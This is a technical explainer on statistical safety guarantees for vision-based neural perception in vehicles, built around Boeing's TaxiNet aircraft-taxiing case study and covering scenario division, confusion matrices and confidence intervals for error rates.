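# Statistical guarantees for learned perception in safety-critical vehicles and aircraft ground operations

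## The steering loop and what a guarantee about it says

Some experimental aircraft, cars and robots work out where they are by passing camera images through a neural network, a program that engineers train on labelled examples instead of writing out its rules. The network makes mistakes, and nobody can list in advance all the images that will cause them. Engineers can, however, count its errors on thousands of images for which they know the right answers. Statistical guarantees for learned perception use those test results to bound the chance that the whole vehicle, including its steering and physics, does something unsafe. The work draws on statistics, control engineering and formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves mathematically that a system meets its requirements.

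Several research groups have used the same test case, an experimental Boeing system called TaxiNet that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centreline.

### TaxiNet and its loop

Boeing developed TaxiNet for Assured Autonomy, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes its steering loop. A forward-facing camera on the right wing takes a picture, and a neural network uses it to estimate two numbers: the *cross-track error*, which is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline in metres, and the *heading error*, which is its angle to the centreline in degrees. A hand-written controller converts these into a steering angle, the aircraft rolls forward, and the camera takes its next picture from a slightly different place.

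The true pair of numbers is the aircraft's *state*. The pair that comes out of the network is the *estimate*, and the network itself is the *perception network*. The whole cycle, from image to estimate to steering to a new state and a new image, is the *closed loop*. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write one turn of such a loop as four equations:

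$$o_t = g(s_t, e_t), \qquad \hat{s}_t = h(o_t), \qquad u_t = \pi(\hat{s}_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, u_t)$$

At time $t$, the sensor $g$ produces an image $o_t$ from the state $s_t$ and from $e_t$, which stands for everything else that affects the image, such as light and weather. The perception network $h$ computes the state estimate $\hat{s}_t$ from the image, the controller $\pi$ uses the estimate to pick a steering command $u_t$, and the dynamics $f$ determine how the aircraft moves. Engineers can write down $\pi$ and $f$, but nobody has a formula for $g$, and $h$ is too large to reason about by hand.

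For a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxiing at 5 m/s in a flight simulator, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give the controller as

$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat{p} - 0.44\,\hat{\theta}$$

where $\phi$ is the steering angle, $\hat{p}$ the estimated cross-track error and $\hat{\theta}$ the estimated heading error, with distance in metres and angles in degrees. In a time step $\Delta t$ the heading changes by $(v/L)\,\Delta t \tan\phi$ and the sideways position by $v\,\Delta t \sin\theta$, where $v$ is the speed and $L$, also 5 m, is the distance between the front and back wheels.

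Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, simplified the loop enough for a computer to search it exhaustively. The aircraft has five possible positions (centre, left, far left, right, far right) and three headings (straight, left, right). The controller has three actions. It turns the aircraft towards the centreline, or goes straight if the estimated heading already points that way. On the centreline, it steers against any heading error. They analysed two safety properties indicated by their industrial partner: the aircraft never goes more than 8 m from the centreline, which would take it off the taxiway, and never turns more than 35 degrees away from it, which would make recovery difficult. For a different study, Boeing gave Fremont and colleagues a much tighter limit of 1.5 m, so a claim that TaxiNet is safe needs to specify which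 property it refers to.

### Why accuracy on single images falls short

On 11,108 test images, the network in the study by Păsăreanu and colleagues identified the aircraft's position correctly, out of the five options, 62% of the time and its heading, out of the three options, 70% of the time. These percentages don't measure the level of danger.

The accuracy score counts all errors equally, but their consequences differ. The controller treats "left" and "far left" identically, so confusing them does not change the steering. If an aircraft is far left and pointing left but the estimate is "centre, straight", the controller holds its course and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. In the continuous version, a position error of 1 m shifts the steering by 0.74 degrees, and a heading error of about 1.7 degrees in the opposite direction cancels that shift. The harm an error does also depends on the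 controller. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) compares taxiing controllers under worst-case perception errors. One that reacts strongly to cross-track error over-corrects and runs off the runway, while one that reacts strongly to heading error drifts off course while the estimate shows it aligned.

Errors also accumulate, and an accuracy figure doesn't reflect this because it is the same whether mistakes are consecutive or far apart. For example, an aircraft may be on the centreline and pointing straight when the network estimates that it is to the right. The controller turns left, which puts the aircraft left of centre and pointing left. If the next estimate is "centre, straight", the controller holds course and the aircraft moves to the far left. Another "centre, straight" estimate takes it off the taxiway. All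 three misreadings of position and heading occur in the test data. If the estimates after the first mistake had been correct, the controller would have steered the aircraft back.

The same goes for average error. If the network places the aircraft 2 m too far right in every image, the steering law above settles only when the estimate is zero, which leaves the aircraft 2 m to the left of the line. Errors of 2 m that fall randomly to either side have the same average size but largely cancel out.

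Real failures seem to come in clusters. Fremont and colleagues simulated more than 4,000 randomly drawn runs of 30 seconds each. The aircraft started up to 8 m off the centreline and had 10 seconds to come within 1.5 m of it, then had to stay there. With an early version of TaxiNet, it managed this in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%. When they repeated the failed runs with true positions fed to the controller, every failure disappeared, so perception errors had caused all of them. Many of these errors had lasting causes, such as the intersection about 1,450 m down the runway, where another runway hides the markings and the aircraft veered off. On clear afternoons, the aircraft's own shadow lay across the picture. With the best version retrained on new images, the aircraft left the runway in 0.6% of runs, but it still handled the intersection poorly.

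Then there is a subtler problem: the estimates decide what the camera sees next. Test images come from some collection of positions, and a vehicle that steers by its own estimates may end up in other ones. This mismatch is *closed-loop shift*. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, measured its effect on a simulated robot that finds its way around rooms full of chairs. They gave its obstacle detector a safety margin in two ways, once by averaging over the positions the robot might occupy and once by taking the worst position in each room. In 100 new rooms the averaged version missed obstacles more often than its stated limit allowed, at every limit they tried. The worst-position version stayed within its limits. (The comparison mixes two effects, since a single miss at any moment made the whole trial count as a miss, so accumulation is at work here along with the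 shift.)

Research on self-driving cars faces the same gap, between open-loop and closed-loop tests. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that an open-loop test scores a system on states that an expert driver reached, while a closed-loop test scores it on states that the system itself brings about. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses published results for seven driving systems to compare the average error of their predicted paths with their driving scores in a simulator. The rank correlation was −0.36, so systems with less error tended to drive better, but with only seven systems this could easily be chance. UniAD, the system with the smallest path error, had the second-worst driving score. Newer open-loop scores that penalise collisions and leaving the road correlated much more strongly with driving scores,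 at 0.90 across eight systems. Tests on single predictions can therefore be informative if the score reflects consequences. This evidence concerns planned paths rather than position estimates, so it applies to TaxiNet only by analogy.

### The nested guarantee

What an engineer wants, then, is a statement about runs. The form such a statement takes has one probability inside another. In the theorem of Peper and colleagues it reads, with their symbols put partly into words:

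$$\Pr_{\text{test data}}\Big[\ \Pr_{\text{run}}\big(\text{the run is safe}\big) \ge 1-\beta\ \Big] \ge 1-\alpha$$

With confidence $1-\alpha$ over the draw of the test data, a run is safe with probability at least $1-\beta$.

The inner number, $\beta$, is about the vehicle. It has no meaning until someone specifies where a run starts, how many time steps it lasts, what surroundings it takes place in, and which property counts as safe. For TaxiNet, a run might start on the centreline with a straight heading, last a set number of steps, and count as safe if the aircraft never goes more than 8 m from the centreline. The chance of failure stays the same or rises as the run gets longer.

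The outer number, $\alpha$, limits how often the procedure produces a false bound. The true chance of a safe run is fixed but unknown, and the bound varies with the test data. If a hundred teams each collected fresh images and computed a bound at $\alpha = 0.01$, on average at least 99 of the bounds would be true. Any others would be false because the test data were misleading, and no team could tell from its own results whether its bound was true.

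"99% confidence" does not mean "99% safe". A guarantee can hold with 99% confidence and establish only that at least 70% of runs are safe, which is far too low for an aircraft. Suppose a vehicle completes 100 independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure chance per run were $b$, the probability of that result would be $(1-b)^{100}$. Ruling out every $b$ for which this probability is below 1% leaves failure chances up to about 4.5%, so the engineers can claim with 99% confidence that at least 95.5% of runs are safe. At 90% confidence, the same 100 runs let them claim 97.7%. The vehicle is the same in both cases, but the second claim carries a greater risk of being wrong.

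$\alpha$ and $\beta$ rest on somewhat different assumptions. For $\alpha$, the data must be independent draws from the system as it operates. The theorem requires independent runs of the same vehicle in the same environment. Păsăreanu and colleagues, who work from images instead of runs, require independent, representative images for every state, from a distribution that stays fixed over time. For $\beta$, the equations for the controller and the dynamics must be right, and the surroundings in operation must match those of the test. That last condition is demanding. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) found in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that TaxiNet's accuracy on heading fell from 91% on bright images to 54% on dark ones.

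The four equations above also assume that $e_t$, which covers conditions such as light and weather, is drawn independently at every step. A shadow can stay in the picture for minutes, and a model that redraws it at every step can understate how often mistakes come in a row. Neither $\alpha$ nor $\beta$ includes the chance that an assumption is false. If the test images come from a sunny week and the aircraft then taxis through snow, the 1% does not apply to those conditions.

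Other work nests probabilities in the same way but defines them differently, so "95% safe" can mean quite different things in two guarantees. In the guarantee of Dixit and colleagues, the outer probability is again over the draw of the calibration data, at 99%, but the inner probability is over new rooms, and a room counts as safe only if the robot avoids collisions from every permitted starting point.

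### From test data to a bound

The hundred test runs above already gave a guarantee of the right form, and more runs could strengthen it. Independent, randomly drawn runs support a statistical guarantee, so Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* is a little too strong in concluding that testing alone cannot provide guarantees. But the number of runs needed is a problem. The article quotes the computer scientist Sayan Mitra: "People carry out tests until they've exhausted their resources and patience." Showing with 99% confidence that the failure chance is below one in a million takes about 4.6 million runs without a single failure, which at 30 seconds each is more than four years of non-stop taxiing. If the engineers then change the controller, they must start again, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

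The opposite approach is to prove something about the network for every image it could receive. Verification tools can do this for modest networks with few inputs. The user gives a range for each input, and the tool bounds the output. But a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels has 216,000 inputs, and Katz and colleagues point out that the user would also have to define all the images in pixel space that look like a runway. They instead trained a second network, a generator, that draws a plausible runway image for any given state, and verified the two networks joined together. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), they still had to shrink the images to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels and replace the generator with a simpler one. The taxiing benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026)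 has the same structure, with four inputs in place of the image, two for the aircraft's state and two for whatever else varies in the picture.

A proof of this sort covers the images that the generator can produce, and it holds for the real aircraft only as far as those images resemble the camera's. The methods are improving. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reached a definite result for every starting state of a greyscale emergency-braking benchmark and for over 80% in the colour version. It still describes the verification of vision-based systems as "largely open".

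Statistical methods fall between these extremes. They use data for the camera and the network, which nobody can model, and mathematics for the controller and the dynamics, which engineers understand. There are two main approaches.

One approach is to count how often errors occur and compute the chance of failure. For each true state, engineers tabulate how often the network gives each possible estimate. The resulting table of probabilities, called a *perception abstraction*, replaces the camera and network in a model of the whole loop, which also includes the controller and dynamics. Software called a probabilistic model checker then uses this model to compute $\beta$, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. Because the counts are finite, the probabilities in the table have confidence intervals, to which $\alpha$ refers. The method needs only the network's outputs, so the size of the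 network doesn't matter. If the controller changes, engineers can reuse the table and rerun only the computation, as long as the images for each state remain representative.

The other route is to limit how large errors are and prove safety within the limit. Quanta Magazine compares it to driving with a bad speedometer. A driver who knows that the reading is never off by more than 5 mph can avoid speeding by staying 5 mph under the limit. The limit on perception error is called a *perception contract*. Engineers can also work backwards from the controller and dynamics to find the contract. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses these alone to derive the weakest condition on the sequence of estimates that still keeps the aircraft safe. Engineers then have to use test data to show that the network meets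 the contract, for instance through conformal prediction, which sets an error margin from held-out examples. Here $\beta$ is the chance that an error exceeds the limit at some point during a run, and $\alpha$ again accounts for the chance that the data are unrepresentative.

Counting yields a number for any network, which is useful when the network is as error-prone as TaxiNet. A contract gives a proof that covers every error within the limit, in any order, so the proof still holds under a persistent shadow as long as the errors it causes stay within that limit. But as Watson and colleagues note, a contract provides no measure of how safe the system is once the network fails to meet it.

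## Dividing the operating conditions into scenarios

A vehicle's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions it is meant to operate in. For a car, these might be certain roads, in daylight, without snow. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, trace the idea to the car industry and note that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has a similar definition for any system based on AI. A full description lists the relevant parameters, such as speed, rain and time of day, with a range for each. It also records how the parameters depend on one another, since heavy rain doesn't fall from a clear sky and the right landing speed depends on the weather. Christensen and colleagues consider some of these dependencies almost impossible to define in advance, so the description is always an approximation.

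### From a domain to a list

Even a modest domain contains infinitely many combinations of light, weather and place, but test data are finite. Watson and colleagues have someone who knows the application choose a short list of *environment conditions*, such as bright light and dark light, and supply separate test data for each. The network's errors also depend on where the vehicle is, so each combination of condition and true state needs its own set of images. The simplified TaxiNet model has fifteen states, so two lighting conditions require thirty sets.

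A *scenario* is an environment condition $e$ together with a fixed number $H$ of time steps spent in it, which Watson and colleagues write as the pair $(e, H)$. Their two TaxiNet scenarios are 20 steps in bright light and 20 steps in dark light. Because the duration is fixed, engineers can later join scenarios end to end.

Conditions can also be based on track shape instead of weather. Watson and colleagues do this for a simulated model race car that navigates using 21 laser distance readings, dividing the track into left turns, right turns and straights, each lasting 30 steps. The condition changes the car's controller and movement as well as its perception. The analysis assumes that the car always identifies the segment type correctly, so the guarantee does not cover mistakes in that identification.

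### Why pooled figures mislead

When Watson and colleagues split Boeing's images by lighting, they found that TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91.25% on bright images but 53.87% on dark ones, a gap that was not visible in the combined results. The heading errors on dark images are also biased toward one side, so they don't cancel out over a run. When the aircraft was on the centreline and pointing straight, the network was right on 964 bright images, and on 44 it placed the aircraft on the centreline but turned to that side. On dark images it was right 499 times and made the same mistake 621 times. When the aircraft was turned to that side, the network was right on 473 dark images and answered "centre, straight" on only one. When the aircraft was turned to the other side, the network was right on 84 dark images and answered "centre, straight" on 188.

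If engineers put all the images into one table, they get a weighted average. Writing $p_e(y \mid s)$ for the probability of estimate $y$ when the true state is $s$ and the condition is $e$, the pooled probability is

$$p_{\text{pooled}}(y \mid s) = \sum_e w_e(s)\, p_e(y \mid s)$$

where $w_e(s)$ is the share of the images of state $s$ that come from condition $e$. The bright and dark figures average to the 70% that Păsăreanu and colleagues found for the pooled images if about 43% of those images are bright.

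The average over lighting conditions is correct for a single image drawn at random from the dataset's mix of lighting. For a whole run, it is correct only if the lighting is redrawn at every step in the dataset's proportions, independently of earlier steps, which is how Watson and colleagues define their "pooled" condition. This assumption fails for an aircraft that taxies at dusk, because it may spend the whole run in poor light.

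Suppose the heading errors are independent once the lighting is fixed. A pooled error rate of 30% gives a chance of $0.30^3$, or 2.7%, of three wrong headings in a row. If the light stays the same for all three images, the chance is 0.07% in bright light and 9.8% in dark light, which averages to 5.6% in the 43:57 mixture. The pooled figure is therefore about half the chance for the average run and just over a quarter of the chance for a dark run, but far above the chance for a bright run. The whole-vehicle results follow the same pattern. For 40 steps from a start that is very probably centred and straight, the model of Watson and colleagues gives a worst-case failure chance of 3% in constant bright light, 55% in constant dark light and 31% with the pooled table.

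Pooling can also give misleading results for individual states. If a team photographed the centreline mostly at noon and the taxiway edges mostly in the evening, each row of the pooled table would describe a different mix of lighting conditions.

### Searching for failures with VerifAI

Lighting is an easy condition to guess, but Fremont and colleagues found less obvious ones by looking for runs in which TaxiNet failed. They used VerifAI, a toolkit that runs a simulator repeatedly, choosing the settings for each run and recording how the system performed. Boeing supplied the network without saying which images it had been trained on, so the researchers could not aim their tests at known gaps in the training data.

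They described the surroundings in Scenic, a programming language for random scenes, and varied these things:

- the time of day, from 6 am to 6 pm
- the type of cloud, out of six, and the amount of rain, which only some cloud types allow
- the starting position, up to 8 m to either side of the centreline and up to 2,000 m down the runway
- the starting heading, up to 30 degrees off

Many runs started outside Boeing's limit of 1.5 m from the centreline, so the researchers applied the weaker rule from the previous section, which allows 10 seconds to get within that limit. VerifAI scored each run by how close it came to breaking the rule or how badly it broke it, which is more informative than pass or fail.

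The researchers plotted the scores against each parameter and found that TaxiNet met the rule in almost every late-morning run but consistently failed in the early morning. At 8 am it did much worse under dark stratus cloud than under a clear sky, while at 2 pm the reverse was true. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow appeared in the camera images shortly after noon and was much fainter under cloud. To test whether the shadow explained the afternoon results, they ran clear-sky simulations at evenly spread times of day, with and without shadows. Without shadows, the erratic afternoon performance disappeared.

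In a division into bright and dark, noon and 2 pm both count as bright, but TaxiNet does very well at noon and badly at 2 pm. A "bright" dataset that contains both therefore repeats the pooling error on a smaller scale. *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis* (He, Yu and colleagues) reports the same pattern in a similar taxiing system whose network was trained on images taken at 9 am. The system's success rate stayed high until about 1 pm, then dropped sharply once part of the wing cast a shadow on the runway.

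A table of errors by aircraft state can't show the runway intersection that sends TaxiNet off course, because the state doesn't include how far down the runway the aircraft is. The intersection needs its own environment condition that lasts as long as the aircraft takes to cross it.

Fremont and colleagues then retrained the network on new simulated images, keeping the size of the training set the same:

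| Training images | Runs that met the weaker rule | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random draws from the Scenic program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread draws from the same program | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra weight on the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The last network did better at the intersection, though it still typically strayed several metres there, and it did worse than the other retrained networks over the rest of the runway. Training on more images of a failure doesn't always help. When the researchers trained a retrained network further with 20% more images, all from the intersection, the share of successful runs fell from 82% to 73%. They call a 14% failure rate "clearly not good enough" for a safety-critical system, but note that TaxiNet is a prototype that nobody intends to deploy.

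Retraining also removed the dependence on time of day and cloud, so a list of environment conditions is specific to the network it was made for. Splitting by light is essential for the original TaxiNet and much less important for its successors, while the intersection matters for all the networks.

Search helps engineers find the settings that cause failures, but the share of its tests that fail isn't the system's failure rate. One of VerifAI's methods shifts its tests towards settings that have already caused failures. After about 1,200 runs with a retrained network, it placed 79% of the starting points between 1,400 and 1,600 m, a stretch that makes up a tenth of the runway. If every run starting there failed and no other run did, the failure rate would be 10% for starting points spread evenly along the runway, but 79% among the tests. A search that finds no failures doesn't guarantee safety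 either, because there may be failures in settings it didn't test. The 4,000 randomly drawn runs do support a statistical bound, but only for the simulator and for the distribution in the Scenic program, which makes every daylight hour equally likely and excludes night.

### Where to draw the lines

Conditions chosen by an expert are practical because people can recognise them, as they can darkness, before a run starts. They also don't depend on the test results, so they can't accidentally make the network look better than it is. But an expert who chose "bright" and "dark" would have missed the shadow.

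Dividing by observed error catches such cases but brings two dangers. The first is that the division can be circular. "Images that the network gets wrong" is useless as a condition because nobody knows during a run which images those are. The condition has to be restated as something observable, as when Fremont and colleagues turned poor afternoon scores into "clear sky, shadow in view" and checked that with new simulations. The second danger is that a group can look good by chance. If 100 groups of 100 images each all have a true error rate of 10%, the best-looking group will typically show only three or four errors, and an engineer who declares it a safe condition with a 3% error rate understates the true rate. Choosing the division with one set of images and counting errors on another avoids this bias.

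Splitting the operating conditions more finely makes each table describe something more uniform, but leaves fewer images for each row. Boeing's 11,108 test images come to about 740 for each of TaxiNet's fifteen states. If the network is wrong 30% of the time in some state, 740 images are enough to estimate that rate to within about 3 percentage points at 95% confidence. Dividing the images evenly by two kinds of light leaves 370 and a margin of about 5 points. Dividing them again by six cloud types leaves about 60 and a margin of about 11 points. Real datasets are less even, so the rarest states run short of images first. A split is useful only if it separates conditions with different errors, especially errors that change the steering, so engineers can merge two cloud types if the network makes the same mistakes under both.

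Some conditions have no natural boundaries. Watson and colleagues model a change of light as a switch from one table to another and leave gradual change to future work. Engineers can divide fading light into bands, but each band's table still pools images from different light levels. If most of the images come from the brighter end of a band, the table will understate the errors in a run at the darker end. Collecting every image at the band's worst light level would avoid this, provided engineers know which level that is. TaxiNet's shadow problem shows that in the afternoon it isn't the darkest. Conditions can also interact. In a study by He and colleagues that varied image brightness and contrast together, with 1,500 images in each run, no straight line separated the settings that kept the aircraft near the centreline from those that didn't.

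No method of division helps with a condition that nobody thought of. A list of weather and lighting conditions, for example, would not include dirt on the camera lens. He et al. simulated such dirt by adding a black square 10 pixels wide to the image. In most places the square made little difference, but near the horizon or the front wheel it made the aircraft stray much farther.

Christensen and colleagues try to reduce the reliance on foresight by building the domain from recorded operating data. Each recorded point, such as a particular combination of altitude, speed and visibility, becomes the centre of a bell-shaped function $a_i(x)$ that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 away from it. The functions combine into one score,

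$$a(x) = 1 - \prod_i \big(1 - a_i(x)\big)$$

and a new situation $x$ belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold. Held-out data set the threshold, so that it excludes no more than a chosen share of genuine operating points. This avoids claiming combinations that the vehicle has never met, and a monitor could apply the same test during operation. It works only for parameters that somebody recorded, though, and dirt on a lens is usually not among them.

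Engineers can also restrict the operating domain instead of describing it better. The simulated race car is much worse at left turns than at right turns, so Watson and colleagues suggest that running it only on a clockwise track might be acceptable.

### Coverage in road-vehicle standards

Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) deal with this step for cars. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) concerns hazards that arise although no component has broken, for example because the system fails to perceive its surroundings correctly. *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (ISO 34502, 2022) adds a scenario-based testing procedure for limited-access highways. Both are still in their first edition. ISO is revising ISO 21448, but the new text was still a working draft in July 2026.

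In this literature, "scenario" has a different meaning. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), a draft of the present standard, defines a scenario by a sequence of scenes, actions and events, such as another car cutting in and braking. Engineers often start with a "logical" scenario that gives ranges for speeds, distances and weather, then pick exact values to get a "concrete" scenario they can run. An environment condition such as "dark" resembles a logical scenario that describes the surroundings but not the traffic.

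ISO 21448 treats known and unknown scenarios separately and requires evidence about both. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), engineers must identify the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour. They must also test for scenarios they have not identified, for instance with simulation and randomised tests, and then evaluate the remaining risk from unknown scenarios. The method of Watson and colleagues starts from a finished list of scenarios, so it has no step for testing unidentified ones.

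ISO 34502 calls for a representative set of test scenarios with which "to argue a sufficient coverage of the relevant scenario space". It allows numerical targets, for example that the perception system passes on wrongly perceived objects less than once in $y$ hours of operation, or that undesired behaviour in a given scenario has a relative frequency below $x$. Developers have to derive $x$ and $y$ from general principles of acceptable risk or from regulations. A target may also be a comparison, such as preventing every accident that a competent and careful human driver would prevent.

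ISO 34502 leaves the weaknesses of particular systems, including the errors of a machine-learning classifier, to a separate analysis of the system. A regulator can therefore apply the same catalogue of scenarios to many manufacturers' vehicles. But such a catalogue would probably not have revealed TaxiNet's afternoon problem, which came from how one network responded to its own aircraft's shadow. Engineers who want error rates for each condition need both the catalogue and the system analysis.

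*SCOUT* (2025) defines "coverage" as the degree to which a dataset encompasses all the possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in the operational design domain. Nobody has a complete list of these, so any coverage percentage is relative to the list the engineers drew up. Even 100% coverage can provide very little evidence, since a dataset with one image from each listed condition would cover the whole list but support no useful bound on the error rate in any of them.

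## Bounding how often perception is wrong

With a list of environment conditions and a set of labelled images for each, engineers can run the network on every image and count its answers. They record the counts in a *confusion matrix*, which has one row for each true state and one column for each possible estimate. Păsăreanu and colleagues published TaxiNet's confusion matrices for Boeing's 11,108 test images. This is the one for heading, with each count also shown as a fraction of its row:

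| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 (0) | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) | 1,972 |

If $C(s,y)$ is the number of images of true state $s$ that the network read as $y$, the estimated probability of that reading is

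$$\hat{p}(y \mid s) = \frac{C(s,y)}{\sum_{y'} C(s,y')}$$

For example, 2,101 images show the aircraft pointing left (class 1 in the published code). The network classified 91 of them as straight (class 0), a fraction of 0.043. Together, the fractions form a table called a perception abstraction, which stands in for the camera and network.

The dataset has more than three times as many straight images as left ones, but this doesn't distort the fractions, because each fraction is calculated from its own row's total. A new controller doesn't distort them either, because it changes how often the vehicle visits each state but not the chance of each estimate in that state (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026, *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*).

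Păsăreanu and colleagues made a five-by-five table for position and a three-by-three table for heading. Their model multiplies the two probabilities, which assumes that errors in position and heading are independent. They note that a single table covering both would be more precise. The same 11,108 images would then be spread across 225 cells instead of 34.

### Putting an interval around each number

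The true probability behind the 0.043 is unknown, and another 2,101 images would give a slightly different fraction. Engineers therefore replace each fraction with a confidence interval. The usual choice in this field is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. For $k$ errors in $n$ images, its lower limit $L$ is the error rate at which $k$ or more errors would occur with probability $\alpha/2$. Its upper limit $U$ is the rate at which $k$ or fewer would occur with probability $\alpha/2$:

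$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}L^{i}(1-L)^{n-i}=\frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}U^{i}(1-U)^{n-i}=\frac{\alpha}{2}$$

Software finds both limits directly from the beta distribution, a standard probability distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1:

$$L=\text{BetaInv}\!\left(\tfrac{\alpha}{2};\,k,\,n-k+1\right), \qquad U=\text{BetaInv}\!\left(1-\tfrac{\alpha}{2};\,k+1,\,n-k\right)$$

Here $\text{BetaInv}(q; a, b)$ is the $q$-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. With $k = 91$, $n = 2{,}101$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the interval shows that the network probably misclassifies between 3.5% and 5.3% of left-pointing images as straight.

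A 95% Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever the true value and however few the images. Narrower intervals can fall short of their stated confidence. The textbook margin of $\pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$ is an approximation, and it is zero when there are no errors in the sample. Scarbro and Mangal also decided against the Wilson interval, which behaves better, because with finite data it can contain the true value less often than stated, especially for probabilities near 0 or 1, where many of the cells in a confusion matrix fall.

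Hoeffding's bound makes the same promise with a simpler formula. With probability at least $1-\alpha$,

$$|\hat{p}-p| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

For 2,101 images the margin is 0.030, so the interval runs from 0.014 to 0.073, more than three times the width of the Clopper–Pearson interval. The margin is this wide because the formula does not use $\hat{p}$ and allows for as much random variation as an error rate of 50% would produce, which is far too much when errors are rare. But the formula also works for the average of any independent quantities between 0 and 1, not just right-or-wrong results.

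The probabilities in a row must also add up to 1, and this can narrow the intervals a little. In an example by Scarbro and Mangal with two possible observations, the first has an interval of 0.65 to 0.95 and the second 0.10 to 0.30. The second interval implies that the first probability is between 0.70 and 0.90.

### Errors that never occurred

TaxiNet's test data include 629 images in which the aircraft is far to the right of the centreline. The network classified 224 of them as far right, 254 as right and 151 as centre, but none as left or far left. The estimated probability of classifying a far-right aircraft as left or far left is therefore zero.

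The true probability could be higher. The earlier calculation for 100 test runs without a failure works for $n$ images too, and gives the upper bound

$$U = 1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

which is about 0.48% for 629 images at 95% confidence. (This puts the whole 5% on the upper side, since the lower limit is zero anyway. The two-sided formula above puts only 2.5% there and gives 0.58%.) A handy approximation is $3/n$. Hoeffding's bound, also used one-sidedly, gives 4.9%, ten times as much.

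TaxiNet's results on other images suggest that the zero for far-right images may be luck. Păsăreanu and colleagues' table shows that the network classified 4 of 2,693 left images as right and 4 of 3,304 right images as left, although they write that it makes no "blatant" errors of mistaking left for right. If the network mistook far-right images for left ones as often as it did right images, about 0.12% of the time, a sample of 629 would still contain no such errors 47% of the time.

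An engineer who enters zero for the probability of that mistake removes it from the analysis. This omission is particularly serious for TaxiNet. If the aircraft is far right and pointing straight, and the network reads "left, straight", the controller turns right, and in the published model the aircraft leaves the taxiway in a single step. A proof that omits this path is unsound because it can certify a system as safer than it is. If a network makes no errors on 629 images of each state, entering zero for every unobserved error makes the computed chance of a perception-caused failure zero, even though the same data are compatible with a specific error on one image in 210.

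Păsăreanu and colleagues left the unobserved transitions out of their 2023 confidence analysis. They acknowledge that, strictly, each one needs its own unknown probability, but their software could not handle so many unknowns. In the one comparison they managed, for the heading property over three time steps, including these transitions increased the computing time from about 6 seconds to 141 and barely changed the interval.

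The omission probably also has little effect on the risk of leaving the taxiway, but only because TaxiNet makes so many other errors. When the aircraft is far right and heading straight, the observed errors alone give it about a 7% chance of leaving the taxiway in the next step, and the unobserved error could add at most about half a percentage point. With a better network, unobserved errors could account for most of the risk.

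The work of Peper and colleagues has a similar gap. As published, their algorithm computes intervals only for estimates that occur in the data. In one experiment, they collected 100 estimates in each of 1,008 small regions of the state space. An estimate with a true probability of 1% would be missing from more than a third of samples of that size.

The remedy is to keep every transition and give the unobserved ones an interval from 0 to $U$. However, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* that the algorithms they use to analyse models with interval probabilities require each possible transition to have a lower limit above zero. Engineers can replace the zero with a tiny positive number, which has a negligible effect on a run of limited length. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest analysing the network to prove that a particular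 mistake is impossible. That would justify setting its probability to zero, but it is difficult to define every image that the camera could produce, which the proof requires.

### Sharing the error among many intervals

A 95% interval can miss the true value up to 5% of the time. TaxiNet's two tables have 34 cells, so if each cell gets its own 95% interval, up to 1.7 of the intervals will be wrong on average. The safety calculation requires all 34 intervals to be right at once.

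The standard correction is the union bound, also called the Bonferroni correction. The chance that at least one interval is wrong can't exceed the sum of their separate chances:

$$\Pr(\text{at least one interval is wrong}) \le \sum_{s,y}\alpha_{s,y}$$

Engineers choose the total $\alpha$, the outer number in the nested guarantee, and divide it among the cells. Sharing 5% equally among the 34 cells widens the interval for reading left as straight from 3.5–5.3% to roughly 3–6%. If engineers need a bound like the far-right one for each of TaxiNet's fifteen states, sharing the 5% among those states raises the far-right bound from 0.48% to 0.90%.

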